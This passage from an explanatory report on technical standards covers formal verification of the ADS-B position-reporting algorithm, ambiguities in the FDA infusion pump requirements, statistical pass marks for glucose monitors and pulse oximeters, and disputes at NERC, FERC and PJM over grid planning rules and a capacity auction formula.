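This fault was much easier to find because the standard included tables of correct answers. When Dutle and colleagues ran a single-precision version on them, it got 162 of 232 encodings wrong, along with 46 of 116 local decodings and 28 of 116 global ones. Double precision was far better, but the standard's formula for encoding latitude still gave a bin number that was off by one for 27,259 of the 4.3 billion inputs they tried. A rearranged formula got every one right.

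The researchers rearranged the formulas so that, wherever possible, the computer multiplies or divides by powers of two, which normally causes no rounding error. They proved in PVS that the new formulas are mathematically equivalent to the old ones, and used Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, to show that the code stayed close enough to the exact answers. In *Formal Analysis of the Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*, Dutle, Moscato and colleagues later added a version that uses only whole numbers and extended the proofs from ordinary airborne messages to all four types of CPR message.

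### What the standards bodies adopted

Both programs became reference implementations in the revised standard, DO-260C, according to NASA's *Compact Position Reporting Algorithm*. Dutle calls the faulty conditions "previous" requirements and says the team adjusted them, which suggests the tighter limits were adopted as well. The team also supplied extra test cases that catch some incorrect implementations. The process was slow, though, since GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, dates the earlier edition, DO-260B, to December 2009 and a supplement to DO-260C to December 2020.

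The changes left the algorithm's logic alone, so members could keep using equipment that already worked, which probably made the changes easy to accept. Owners of solar farms, by contrast, had faced the prospect of replacing hardware to meet NERC's ride-through tables.

A proof of one algorithm does not check the rest of the document. In March 2025, RTCA (2025) approved a second set of changes to DO-260C. The changes mainly corrected procedures for testing ADS-B reports and left the requirements unchanged.

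### A shared reference for drug pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with these pumps. The events included more than 500 deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers recalled pumps 87 times in the same period. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) puts 14 of these recalls in the most serious class, where death or serious harm is reasonably likely, and 70 in the second most serious.

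A report does not prove that the pump was at fault, but the FDA saw similar problems across manufacturers and concluded that many came from poor design. In one case, a software defect called "key bounce" occasionally made a pump register one zero as two zeros, so a nurse who typed 10 could have programmed 100.

The FDA's ordinary review was badly suited to finding such defects. According to *Verification of interactive software for medical devices* (Masci, Curzon and colleagues, 2013), a typical application had tens of thousands of pages, the FDA had 90 days to review it, and reviewers worked entirely from documents without evaluating the product.

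Researchers at the FDA and the University of Pennsylvania had already started work on an alternative, the Generic Infusion Pump project. *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model* (Arney, Jetley and colleagues, 2007) describes the project's first subject, the patient-controlled pump. This pump gives a steady dose of painkiller, plus an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button.

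The researchers gathered requirements from published evaluations, patents and conversations with hospital staff and safety specialists, so manufacturers did not have to reveal their designs. They used these requirements to build a model of a generic pump and planned to generate tests from it. Each test would be a series of button presses and sensor readings with the correct responses. The FDA could then test rival pumps against the same reference without seeing anyone's code.

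Some requirements became much more specific as the researchers worked on them. "The pump must not pump air bubbles into the patient" turned into a limit on how long the pump may take to stop after it detects air:

stopping time < volume of tubing ÷ (top pumping speed × (1 + speed error)).

If the tubing holds 0.55 millilitres and the pump can deliver 100 millilitres an hour with an error of up to 10%, it must stop within 18 seconds. The researchers required the rule to hold for the smallest tubing anyone might use. The formula also assumes that all the tubing is between the air sensor and the patient. If a manufacturer puts the sensor halfway along, the pump has only nine seconds to stop.

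### What the English left open

The FDA's draft list for patient-controlled pumps contained 97 requirements, and Masci and colleagues found that almost half could involve the user interface. One of them reads: "Clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump shall require confirmation."

Write C for "the user clears the settings", R for "the user resets the pump" and Q for "the pump asks for confirmation". The sentence could mean

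(C and R) implies Q,

or it could mean

(C or R) implies Q.

Under the first formula, a pump could erase every setting at a single touch without asking for confirmation, as long as it did not also reset itself. The sentence could also mean that the pump must ask only when somebody clears the settings and then resets it. The researchers asked the FDA, which confirmed that "and" meant "or". SC-228's draft rule for drones had needed the same correction.

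A manufacturer still cannot tell from the correct formula whether resetting the pump also changes its settings, or whether the user can clear settings that are already clear. Another requirement calls for "at least two steps" to change a setting, but does not define whether a confirmation counts as a step. A third requires an alert if the pump is paused for "more than t minutes", but it is unclear whether the alert is due at exactly t minutes or just after. Masci and colleagues deliberately left these points open in their formulas. This was the right choice, because readers might otherwise have assumed that the FDA had agreed to a particular answer.

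The rule against overdoses has a more dangerous ambiguity. Arney and colleagues write that the pump delivers a bolus if and only if the total would stay within the maximum dose and enough time has passed since the last bolus. The maximum is an amount per unit of time, but the rule does not define when that period starts.

Suppose that, ignoring the steady dose, the maximum is 6 millilitres an hour, each bolus is 2 millilitres, and the minimum delay between boluses is ten minutes. If the pump resets its count on the hour, a patient could receive three boluses between 1:39 and 1:59 and three more between 2:09 and 2:29, which is 12 millilitres in 50 minutes. If the pump counts the previous 60 minutes instead, the fourth bolus must wait until 2:39. Somebody with clinical experience should read the formulas too, because a pharmacist would probably notice this problem sooner than a logician.

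The researchers also weakened this rule when they turned it into properties to check. The requirement was that the pump *will* deliver a permitted bolus, but the matching property was only that it *may* deliver one. A pump could therefore pass even if it sometimes ignored a legitimate request and left a patient in pain.

### Checking actual pumps

In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) translated the FDA's model of a patient-controlled pump, which had more than 50 states, for a model checker. They found that the model included timeouts but did not specify their length. Some states in which the pump waits for the user had no timeout at all, although one of the FDA's requirements called for an alert if somebody left the programming unfinished. The researchers added the missing limits, generated code from the corrected model, and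 ran it successfully on a real pump.

The model checker could not check every requirement. People have to review the design to check that the pump has a programmable drug library for different kinds of patient. Another requirement was that the self-test at start-up must take no more than t seconds. The model did not include the details of the self-test, so the researchers reinterpreted the requirement to mean that the pump must raise an alarm if the test has not finished within that time. This was reasonable for the model, but a pump whose self-test was always too slow would satisfy the new version by raising an alarm at every start-up, so someone still has to time the test on the real pump.

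Masci and colleagues reconstructed the behaviour of a commercial pump's user interface by reading the manual and systematically trying the pump's functions. They then used PVS to verify the reconstruction against the FDA's requirements. This showed that outsiders can check a pump's interface without the manufacturer's design. However, the proof covers only the behaviour they captured, and their method could easily miss an occasional fault such as key bounce.

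Researchers have also built a realistic interface for the FDA's generic pump so that people can try such methods without a commercial product (*Model-Based Development of the Generic PCA Infusion Pump User Interface Prototype*).

### Why the pump reference stayed voluntary

In 2010, the FDA issued draft guidance that asked manufacturers for more information about design and testing, and it planned to turn this guidance into a binding regulation. It offered the generic model separately, for manufacturers to use or adapt if they wished. Even the final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, is explicitly nonbinding and allows other approaches.

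Manufacturers had little to gain from adopting the model. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* does not claim that the material is complete or correct, and says companies must still verify their own products. A company that used it would therefore do extra work and still go through the normal review. Arney and colleagues had already written in 2007 that most manufacturers avoided formal methods as too complex and slow, and that advocates would have to show that these methods made software faster and cheaper to build. The available academic tools also worked poorly together.

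CPR had an advantage here. One company's receiver has to decode signals from another company's transponder, so every manufacturer benefits when they all use the same reference. Infusion pump makers don't have this incentive, because their pumps never need to communicate with each other. A regulator who wants companies to use a voluntary reference should probably offer something in return, such as a faster review for products that pass its tests.

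### Running a proof on an existing standard

The first and easiest step is to check the standard for gaps and contradictions, as researchers did with the TCAS II rules, and to check that the system can never get stuck. Arney and colleagues point out that these checks require no knowledge of the subject. The next step is to try to prove the standard's main guarantee using only the conditions in the published text. For CPR, the guarantee was that a receiver recovers the right position. If the proof works only with an extra condition, the standard has a gap. The NASA team did the proof in exact arithmetic before considering rounding. This order is best because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from a gap in the standard or from rounding.

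When the tool produces a counterexample, someone should work through it by hand using only the published text, not the formal model. For CPR, this takes two latitudes and a calculator. If the text leads to the wrong answer, it needs changing. If it leads to the right answer, the researchers mistranslated it and can correct the model themselves. If two careful readers get different answers, the wording is ambiguous. Running the model on the standard's own test tables can also catch translation errors.

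A wrong answer in service may also come from using the method outside its limits. uAvionix, which makes ADS-B receivers, investigated an aircraft that seemed to have moved about 99 nautical miles in 38 seconds, a speed of over 9,000 knots. The receiver had been decoding positions relative to its own location, which the standard permits only for aircraft within 180 nautical miles, but the company found that the receiver could detect aircraft more than 220 nautical miles away. In this case the standard was correct, and the receiver needed to reject the distant signals or decode them another way.

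The body that owns the standard should rule on ambiguous cases, as the FDA did with "and", because researchers will be tempted to choose whichever reading lets them finish the proof. Before the proof work begins, the committee should name a few members who know what the text was meant to achieve, and give them a deadline for answering questions. They should put each answer into the standard itself, because the next manufacturer will not see the correspondence. If a correction would force anyone to buy or redesign equipment, the full committee should vote on it.

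## Setting statistical pass marks for medical sensors

Infusion pump makers had little to gain from the FDA's reference model, but glucose sensor makers get an easier route to market if their products meet a list of accuracy criteria. Nobody can prove that a sensor will meet these criteria in every patient, because its errors depend partly on the wearer's body. The FDA has to judge from a sample of readings, so somebody must choose the statistic, the pass mark and the people who supply the sample.

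### Accuracy criteria for sensors that control insulin

A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood glucose every few minutes from a sensor under the skin. An automated insulin delivery system uses these estimates to set the dose from an insulin pump. If a reading is higher than the patient's true glucose, she may get too much insulin, and her glucose may fall dangerously low.

US law automatically puts a new kind of device in the highest-risk class, which needs full approval before sale. In December 2017 Dexcom asked the FDA to put its G6 monitor in a lower class. The FDA agreed 109 days later, on condition that the G6 and any similar monitor meet a set of "special controls". Other manufacturers can now use a simpler process, showing that their monitor is equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added the controls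 to the federal regulations. The controls came from a review of one company's application, not a ballot like NERC's.

The manufacturer must compare the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The table shows what share of readings in adults must be close to the laboratory value. Glucose is given in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and people with diabetes usually aim to keep theirs between 70 and 180.

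| Sensor reading | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Whole range | More than 87% within 20% | No rule |

The regulation also prohibits the worst contradictions between sensor and blood readings. The blood value may never be above 180 when the sensor reads below 70, or below 70 when the sensor reads above 180. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

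A sensor can beat 85% in a study through luck. The regulation therefore applies each percentage in the table to the lower one-sided 95% confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of the sensor's true rate. If p is the share of n readings that are within the margin, a common approximation is

bound = p − 1.645 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

Suppose a study has 500 sensor readings below 70 mg/dL. If 440 of them are within 15 mg/dL of the blood value, p is 88%, the bound is about 85.6%, and the sensor passes. If only 435 are, p is 87%, the bound is about 84.5%, and the sensor fails. A manufacturer that believes in its sensor can collect more data, since the bound would be 86.2% if 87% of 5,000 readings were within 15 mg/dL.

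The formula assumes that the readings are independent, but a sensor that is inaccurate on someone's arm at noon will probably still be inaccurate at 12:15. *Comparator Data Characteristics and Testing Procedures for the Clinical Performance Evaluation* (Eichenlaub, Pleus and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which differences between people accounted for 44% of the variation in sensors' average errors. Suppose the 500 readings came from 25 people, with a correlation of 0.1 between readings from the same person. They would contain about as much information as 172 independent readings. The bound for 440 successes would drop to 83.9%, and the sensor would fail. The regulation does not specify how to calculate the bound, so anyone who copies its percentages should also agree on a formula.

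Another weakness is that the bands are based on the sensor's reading, not the patient's actual glucose. If her glucose is 60 and the sensor shows 80, the reading counts in the middle band, where nearly 30% of readings may miss the narrow margin. A sensor could therefore fail to detect many low episodes and still do well on the readings it shows below 70. The label must report accuracy by actual blood glucose and the rate of missed alerts, so a careful doctor could notice the problem, but the regulation sets no pass mark for either.

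### The dispute over how to run the test

The regulation requires a study that represents the sensor's performance throughout its measuring range. It does not specify how many readings should be low or how fast glucose should be changing, although sensors may be less accurate when glucose is low or changing quickly.

These choices can decide whether a sensor passes. A sensor might be within 20% of the blood value for 90% of readings when glucose is steady, but for only 70% when it is changing fast. If a tenth of the readings come from fast changes, the overall figure is 88%, which is enough to pass the 87% mark with 5,000 independent readings. If three-tenths do, the figure is 84%, which is below the mark, and more readings will not help the sensor pass.

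Eichenlaub and colleagues wrote their proposal for a working group of the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC). They wanted at least 7.5% of the blood measurements to fall in each of four regions:

- glucose below 70 mg/dL;
- glucose above 300;
- glucose falling by more than 1 mg/dL per minute, and on course to go below 70 within half an hour;
- glucose rising by more than 1.5 mg/dL per minute, and on course to go above 250 within half an hour.

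To produce these conditions safely, volunteers eat a meal at a clinic and delay their insulin until their glucose reaches 250 to 300. The insulin then brings it down quickly. In a study of 50 people that used a similar procedure, two of the regions had slightly too small a share of the measurements. When this happens, the researchers suggest discarding the least remarkable measurements until the percentages are right, which in this study meant dropping 165 of 5,285. The method chooses what to drop using only the blood values, so a manufacturer could not use it to hide its sensor's mistakes.

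The IFCC group has since published a full guideline. Pemberton, Andrews and colleagues report in *International clinical opinion on transparency, standardisation, and calibration alignment* that the guideline calls for at least 100 adults, at least 80% of them with type 1 diabetes, because glucose changes fastest in people with type 1. It also calls for faster glucose swings than most manufacturers have used in their main studies.

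The source of the reference blood may be harder to agree on. Blood from a fingertip can contain more glucose than blood from a vein. If a sensor shows 180 when the fingertip value is 160 and the vein value is 150, it is off by 12.5% against fingertip blood and 20% against venous blood, so it meets the 15% margin only with fingertip blood. The IFCC guideline recommends fingertip blood. It excludes "arterialised" blood, which is taken from a vein after treatment to make it resemble arterial blood, as unphysiological. However, Pemberton and colleagues' survey shows that manufacturers tested every FDA-authorised monitor on venous or arterialised blood, and that Dexcom used arterialised blood. Three monitors sold in Europe, including one from Roche, were tested on fingertip blood. The 2024 proposal had a co-author at Roche and none at Abbott, Dexcom or Medtronic, so those three companies should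 have a say before any regulator adopts the protocol. Pemberton and colleagues accept that venous blood may have to be considered if regulators cannot agree.

The IFCC group chose pass marks that match the performance of today's leading monitors. This choice is practical because patients have used those monitors safely for years. But it does not establish how much error a patient can tolerate, and it gives established companies an advantage.

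Other regions have mostly borrowed from the FDA. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, call its criteria a de facto global standard, and a European proposal called eCGM draws heavily on them. The European Union currently has no accuracy criteria specific to these monitors. According to the International Diabetes Federation's *Guaranteeing the quality of CGMs in Europe* (2025), manufacturers and the organisations that certify their products therefore have no clear framework. Pemberton and colleagues found that some monitors were certified in Europe for children as young as two, although no accuracy data for children had been published for them. In New Zealand, companies can sell unsubsidised monitors without any clinical review, as the Australian Diabetes Society's *anzCGM Minimum Standards* (2026) points out.

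Patients' groups want common EU standards soon, but manufacturers are more cautious. MedTech Europe's *Position on quality standards for diabetes technology* (2025) supports standards where there is a "well-defined need", provided that they rest on evidence, fit existing regulations and leave room for innovation. Both sides could probably agree on the test protocol first. Without a shared protocol, two regulators that require the same percentages may be applying quite different standards.

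### How a pooled figure hides a group of patients

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates what percentage of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Researchers check the estimate against a sample of arterial blood. The usual measure of error is the accuracy root mean square, or A-rms:

A-rms = √(average of (reading − true value)²).

If the readings are b points too high on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of s around that average, A-rms equals √(b² + s²). It therefore combines consistent bias with random scatter, and it pools the readings from everyone in the study.

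An oximeter might have a scatter of 1.5 points, with a bias of 0.5 in 90% of the readings and 4 in the remaining 10%, all from people with dark skin. The average squared error is 0.9 × (0.25 + 2.25) + 0.1 × (16 + 2.25), or about 4.1, so A-rms is about 2.0, well within a limit of 3. For the people with dark skin alone, A-rms is about 4.3. They would have to supply more than 41% of the readings before the pooled A-rms exceeded the limit.

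The earlier testing rule required at least ten volunteers, at least two of them "darkly pigmented", according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. If two of the ten had the 4-point bias and everyone contributed equally, A-rms would be 2.4, and the oximeter would still pass. The rule did not require anyone to look at the results for people with dark skin separately, and two people would have been too few for a reliable estimate.

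Real oximeters do have this kind of bias, though it is usually smaller. In an experiment on pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment makes the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Laboratory researchers reported differences between people with light and dark skin as early as 2005. The problem got much wider attention in 2020, when a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* looked at patients whose oximeters read 92 to 96%, high enough that a doctor might send them home. According to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients with these readings.

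A larger British study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), measured skin colour with an instrument instead of relying on race. It tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given to covid patients for use at home, comparing 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood samples. The readings were only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher, on average, in patients with darker skin. But when the true level was 92% or lower, every model read above 94% at least 2.3 times as often for darker skin as for lighter skin. Across models, the rate of these misreadings ranged from 1.2 to 26.9% for lighter skin and from 7.6 to 62.2% for darker skin.

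A small bias can have a large effect because doctors and patients act on a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 94%, the true level is 92%, the scatter is 1.5 points and the errors follow a bell curve. About 16% of readings will be above the threshold if the upward bias is 0.5 points, and half will be if it is 2 points.

### The FDA's proposed test

The FDA warned about oximeter accuracy in February 2021, held expert panels in 2022 and 2024, and asked for public comments in between. The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposes a much larger study. *Laser-based pulse oximetry* describes another new draft, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

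| | Earlier rule | ISO draft, 2025 | FDA draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of volunteers | 10 | 24 | 150 |
| Minimum with the darkest skin | 2 | 6 | 38 |

Under the FDA draft, researchers would sort volunteers into three groups using a ten-point colour chart, with at least a quarter in each group. They would also measure skin colour with an instrument and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. A-rms would have to be below 3 points overall. The difference in bias between any two groups would have to be below 1.5 points when the true oxygen level is above 85%, and below 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85%. The same limits would apply to the change in bias across a wide range of instrument-measured skin colour. The manufacturer would have to show with 95% confidence that the sensor meets all these limits, as with the glucose criteria.

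The oximeter in the worked example would fail, because its groups differ by 3.5 points. But some of the British models had gaps well below 1.5 points and still missed low oxygen more than twice as often in patients with darker skin. The FDA's limits would therefore stop the worst devices but would not make the risk equal across skin tones.

Clinicians disagree about how much skin colour matters compared with other errors. *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit* found no clear bias by skin colour in three oximeters, two of which failed the FDA's 2013 accuracy guidance. Its main concern was random error, and it also found that readings were too high more often in older patients. These findings are a good reason not to concentrate on one cause, but large random errors also make a bias harder to detect, and the British study was designed to detect a difference of 1.5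 points. Other researchers object to judging skin colour by eye. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in a Commercial Smartphone and Smartwatch Device* cites data suggesting that visual scales such as the one then in use should be replaced. The FDA's draft partly meets this objection by requiring an instrument as well as a chart.

Manufacturers' obvious objection is cost, since they would need fifteen times as many volunteers, each willing to have their oxygen lowered while researchers draw arterial blood. The draft offers some relief, because a company might not need a new clinical study if it changes a device without affecting the optics, signal processing or algorithm. Some companies already advertise performance across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an A-rms of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones". That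 is a good figure, but a buyer would still need the results by group, because an oximeter with a scatter of 1.2 points, no bias in three-quarters of readings and a bias of 2.1 points in the rest would also have an A-rms of 1.6%.

The draft has no force yet, and even the final version will only be a recommendation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters as "under construction", below both of its priority lists. According to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the FDA moved the final guidance up to its second-tier list for the following twelve months in October 2026. The FDA publishes documents on that list if it has the resources.

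### Who should set the mark and who should be tested

A committee setting a pass mark needs someone who understands the physics of the sensor. An optical engineer could have predicted that skin pigment might affect an oximeter, which shines red light through skin. The committee also needs the patients and clinicians who act on the readings, because they know which errors do the most harm. For an oximeter used at home, the worst error is a reassuring reading for someone who should be in hospital. A limit on missed cases would address this more directly than a limit on average bias, although testing it would require many more low-oxygen readings. For a glucose monitor, the company that makes the insulin pump should take part too, because the pump will act on the monitor's errors.

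The sample should include every group in which the sensor is likely to behave differently, with enough people in each for a separate pass mark. The FDA's oximeter draft still falls short because it relies on tests of healthy adults, while many people who depend on oximeters are old or seriously ill. But each extra pass mark makes a good device more likely to fail by chance. If a device has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing them all. It is better to choose a few groups for physical or clinical reasons and make the study large enough to judge each one properly.

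Some omissions are visible before a device goes on sale. The device may be approved for children when the study had only adults, or the published summary may give one accuracy figure with no breakdown. AONL's *FDA releases guidance to improve pulse oximeter accuracy* mentions research that found "low but improving uptake" of reporting on participants' diversity in the FDA's public summaries.

Other omissions appear only when someone checks the sensor against a different kind of measurement. Sleep clinics often use oximeters to judge how severe a patient's sleep apnoea is. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, identified breathing events from airflow and then checked how many also met the oxygen criterion. The oxygen-based method detected roughly 20% fewer of these events in Black participants than in white ones, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry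 may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). A clinic that relied on the oximeter alone could have given some of those patients too mild a diagnosis without noticing the error.

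## Disputes over what an adopted rule means

Agreeing on a number does not end the arguments about it. A glucose monitor can meet the FDA's 15% margin when compared with fingertip blood and miss it when compared with blood from a vein. On the North American grid, utilities and FERC argued for more than six years about a footnote that let utilities plan to cut off customers. Another dispute began when a published formula set the price of generating capacity in part of Delaware, Maryland and Virginia. The grid operator there, PJM Interconnection, thought the price was wrong and tried to change the formula before announcing the result. An appeals court ruled that the change came too late, and customers paid about $183 million more.

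### A footnote about cutting off customers

In the earlier example of two power lines feeding a town, the test was whether either line could carry the whole load if the other failed. In 2007 the planning standard TPL-002 applied this kind of test to the failure of any single piece of equipment, and its main table did not allow any customers to lose power. However, footnote b allowed utilities to plan to interrupt customers who depended on a single line, and "some local Network customers" in the "affected area". The footnote did not specify how many customers "some" meant or how far the area extended.

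The exception was uncontroversial for outages that the planner could not prevent, such as when a village's only line fails. The argument was about customers whose own supply still works but whom the utility disconnects to relieve an overload elsewhere. Engineers call such disconnections non-consequential load loss, which FERC defined as the loss of planned firm load that the failed equipment did not directly serve.

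In Order 693, issued in March 2007, FERC approved 83 of NERC's standards and told NERC to revise 56 of them. One of the revisions was to clarify footnote b. FERC believed utilities should not plan on non-consequential load loss after a single failure. In June 2010 it said it would accept a regional variation, or exceptions for individual cases, at the "fringes" of the network if technically justified.

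NERC sent FERC a new footnote in March 2011. It allowed planned disconnection "in limited circumstances" if the planner documented it, considered alternatives and put the plan through an "open and transparent stakeholder process". The footnote did not limit how much power a utility could cut off or define the circumstances or the process.

NERC's drafting team had considered a numerical limit but found no data to support any particular figure. The team also thought a single number would be arbitrary because networks differ so much. NERC argued that the choice between building a new line and accepting an occasional local power cut was about cost and quality of service, not the reliability of the wider grid. State regulators said they had the authority to decide which households and businesses to cut off. NERC was also reluctant to approve individual plans because it would later have to check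 whether the same utilities had complied.

In April 2012 FERC rejected the footnote through Order 762, *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards*, mainly because it thought nobody could enforce the new text. NERC had explained that auditors would check whether a stakeholder process took place, but not whether the decision was technically sound. FERC worried that a utility could hold a meeting, listen to objections and then approve its own plan.

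The footnote could also cancel the rule it belonged to. In the two-line example, the surviving line can carry 100 MW. If T is the town's demand and D is the amount the planner may disconnect, the test becomes

T − D ≤ 100.

With no limit on D, every town passes, because a planner whose town grows from 120 MW to 300 MW can plan to disconnect 200 MW. FERC made the same point when it complained that a utility could shed as much load as it needed to and still claim to be supplying "whatever customers remain". It also noted that nobody would have to add up the effects of many such exceptions on the network.

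The California State Water Project, which runs very large pumps, told FERC that its transmission planner had already relied on cutting off the pumps instead of upgrading the network, without consulting it, even though it paid for firm service. FERC found the example compelling and told NERC to consider how customers would get notice of such plans.

### Why FERC wanted an exceptions process

A complete ban would have been easier to enforce, but it would have required new equipment wherever a single failure could cause an overload, even in remote places where customers might prefer a rare power cut to a higher bill. The Florida Reliability Coordinating Council pointed out that customers don't pay for projects that a utility doesn't build. FERC had accepted since 2010 that there could be some exceptions, so the question was how to keep them from becoming common.

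FERC asked for comments on a fixed limit, in megawatts, on how much customer load could be disconnected after a single failure, and most commenters opposed it. The transmission company ITC warned that planners, who had started from the assumption that no customers should lose power in that situation, would treat any permitted amount as the default solution. Duke Energy had the opposite concern, that a fixed number might rule out some disconnections that local people would find acceptable.

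FERC agreed that a numerical limit was not enough by itself. If the limit were 50 MW, it wrote, planners might cut off up to 50 MW as their first response to any overload. It also rejected a limit based on a percentage of peak demand. PJM's peak was close to 160,000 MW, so even 1% would have allowed a cut of 1,600 MW, enough to supply a city.

FERC told NERC to consider combining a numerical limit with a review of each case. A planner would have to compare disconnection with other solutions and submit the reasons for its choice. FERC wanted the regional bodies that help enforce the standards to decide each case, with NERC as the final authority. This would let remote areas keep disconnection as a cheap solution, while making it inconvenient enough that planners elsewhere would look for another one.

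The next version of the standard, which merged four planning standards into one, already had the same problem, with a similar exception in footnote 12. FERC proposed to reject that version too. In September 2012 NERC's drafting team set a ceiling of 75 MW, according to NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2012). The team also clarified the regulators' role but, contrary to FERC's suggestion, removed the regional bodies from the process. FERC approved the merged standard in Order 786 the following year.

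For the town with two lines, the ceiling means that disconnection can solve the problem only until demand reaches 175 MW, after which the utility needs another solution. Even before then, the utility has to justify the plan.

A ceiling on lost demand creates a new argument about what counts toward it. After another round of comments, NERC (2012) revised footnote b so that "firm demand" excluded customers directly served by the failed equipment and those who had agreed to interruptible service. Suppose a transformer failure directly cuts off 30 MW, and the utility disconnects another 80 MW to protect the remaining equipment, including 10 MW at a factory with an interruptible contract. The total loss is 110 MW, but only 70 MW counts, so the plan stays under the 75 MW ceiling. This is reasonable because the factory agreed to the risk and the utility could not have saved the first 30 MW by disconnecting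 fewer customers. But a resident who hears that the limit is 75 MW might be surprised by a 110 MW outage.

Several utilities had told FERC that they rarely relied on the old footnote, but NERC had no statistics, so FERC ordered it to collect some. In comments published by NERC, the Snohomish County utility objected that the survey asked about past use under the old standard. The new standard added types of failure that planners had to study, so they might need the exception more often. A committee that wants to know how much an exception will matter should ask companies to apply the draft to their current plans.

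### What an official interpretation may do

NERC also lets a company affected by a requirement ask for an official interpretation of it. A drafting team writes the interpretation, and the ballot body votes on it, as it does on standards. NERC's board then adopts it and sends it to FERC. The interpretation may clarify the requirement but not add to it or change it. If the team finds a gap in the requirement itself, somebody has to propose an amendment.

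This limit protects companies from retroactive rules. An interpretation explains what a requirement has meant since it took effect, so it applies to plans that companies have already completed. If an interpretation could add duties, a company that had read the text sensibly might discover that it had been breaking the rule for years. An amendment, by contrast, has a start date, so companies can prepare for it.

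FERC came close to crossing this line with another part of TPL-002, which required planners to account for protection systems, the relays that detect faults and disconnect faulty equipment. FERC's *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard* describes the interpretation that NERC submitted in November 2009. In March 2010, FERC proposed to reject it and substitute its own, which would have required planners to study what happens when a relay with no backup fails to work. *Interpretation of Transmission Planning Reliability Standard* (2011) explains that FERC dropped this proposal after reading the comments and approved NERC's version. FERC also told its staff and NERC to start a process to identify any reliability problems.

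That was probably the right outcome. A relay failure could be dangerous, but requiring every planner to study it would be a new decision with new costs, and companies should have a chance to argue about it. An interpretation could not have fixed footnote b either, because "some local Network customers" did not imply any particular number, and somebody had to choose one.

A body that issues interpretations can check whether each draft would force a company that already complies under a reasonable reading of the rule to buy, build or redesign something. If it would, the draft is an amendment and should go through the full procedure.

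### A formula with a bad input

PJM manages the grid in all or parts of thirteen states and the District of Columbia. It pays power plants for capacity, a commitment to be available to produce electricity in a future year, and sets the price by auction. Before the auction, PJM publishes how much capacity each zone needs to meet peak demand with a reserve. It accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough, and pays every accepted seller the price of the last offer. If the offers run out first, every seller gets a price cap fixed in advance.

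An invented zone shows how this can go wrong. It leaves out imports from other zones and the fact that PJM uses a demand curve instead of a single quantity. Sellers make these offers:

| Capacity offered | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 600 MW | $30 |
| 300 MW | $50 |
| 100 MW | $70 |
| 20 MW | $120 |

If the zone needs 1,000 MW, the operator accepts the first three offers and pays $70 for all of it, or $70,000 a day.

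Now suppose the operator had expected a large power station and some solar farms to offer another 250 MW at $40. A large station can break down, and solar farms produce less in cloudy weather, so the operator added 200 MW of backup and published a requirement of 1,200 MW. If those plants had taken part, the price would still have been $70. But they stay out, so the zone no longer needs the backup. The formula still sets the requirement at 1,200 MW, and sellers have offered only 1,020, so the price goes to the cap. If the cap is $400, customers pay $408,000 a day, nearly six times as much, for 2% more capacity.

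Something very similar happened in PJM's auction for the year starting in June 2024. PJM published its figures on 29 August 2022 and took offers from 7 to 13 December. It then realised that the requirement for the DPL South zone included backup for large power plants and solar facilities, many of which had not made offers. It estimated that the price there could be four times higher than with a corrected figure, and that the error could cost more than $100 million. PJM held back the results, which were due on 20 December.

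### The attempt to correct it

PJM asked FERC to approve a new rule that would let it lower the requirement when expected plants stayed out of an auction, and to apply the rule to the auction already under way. At the same time, it filed a complaint against its own existing rules, in case FERC preferred that route. In February 2023, three of FERC's four commissioners approved the new rule and dismissed the complaint because PJM no longer needed it. PJM lowered the requirement and announced the results on 27 February.

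Power companies that would have earned more at the higher price took FERC to court. They relied on the filed-rate doctrine, under which a utility may charge only the rates it has filed with FERC and may not change them retroactively. For a capacity auction, the filed rate is the set of auction rules, because nobody knows the price in advance.

FERC argued that the change applied to the future because PJM had not yet set a price or committed any seller to provide capacity. It doubted that sellers had relied on the published requirement. Even if they had, FERC thought avoiding an "exorbitant price increase" mattered more.

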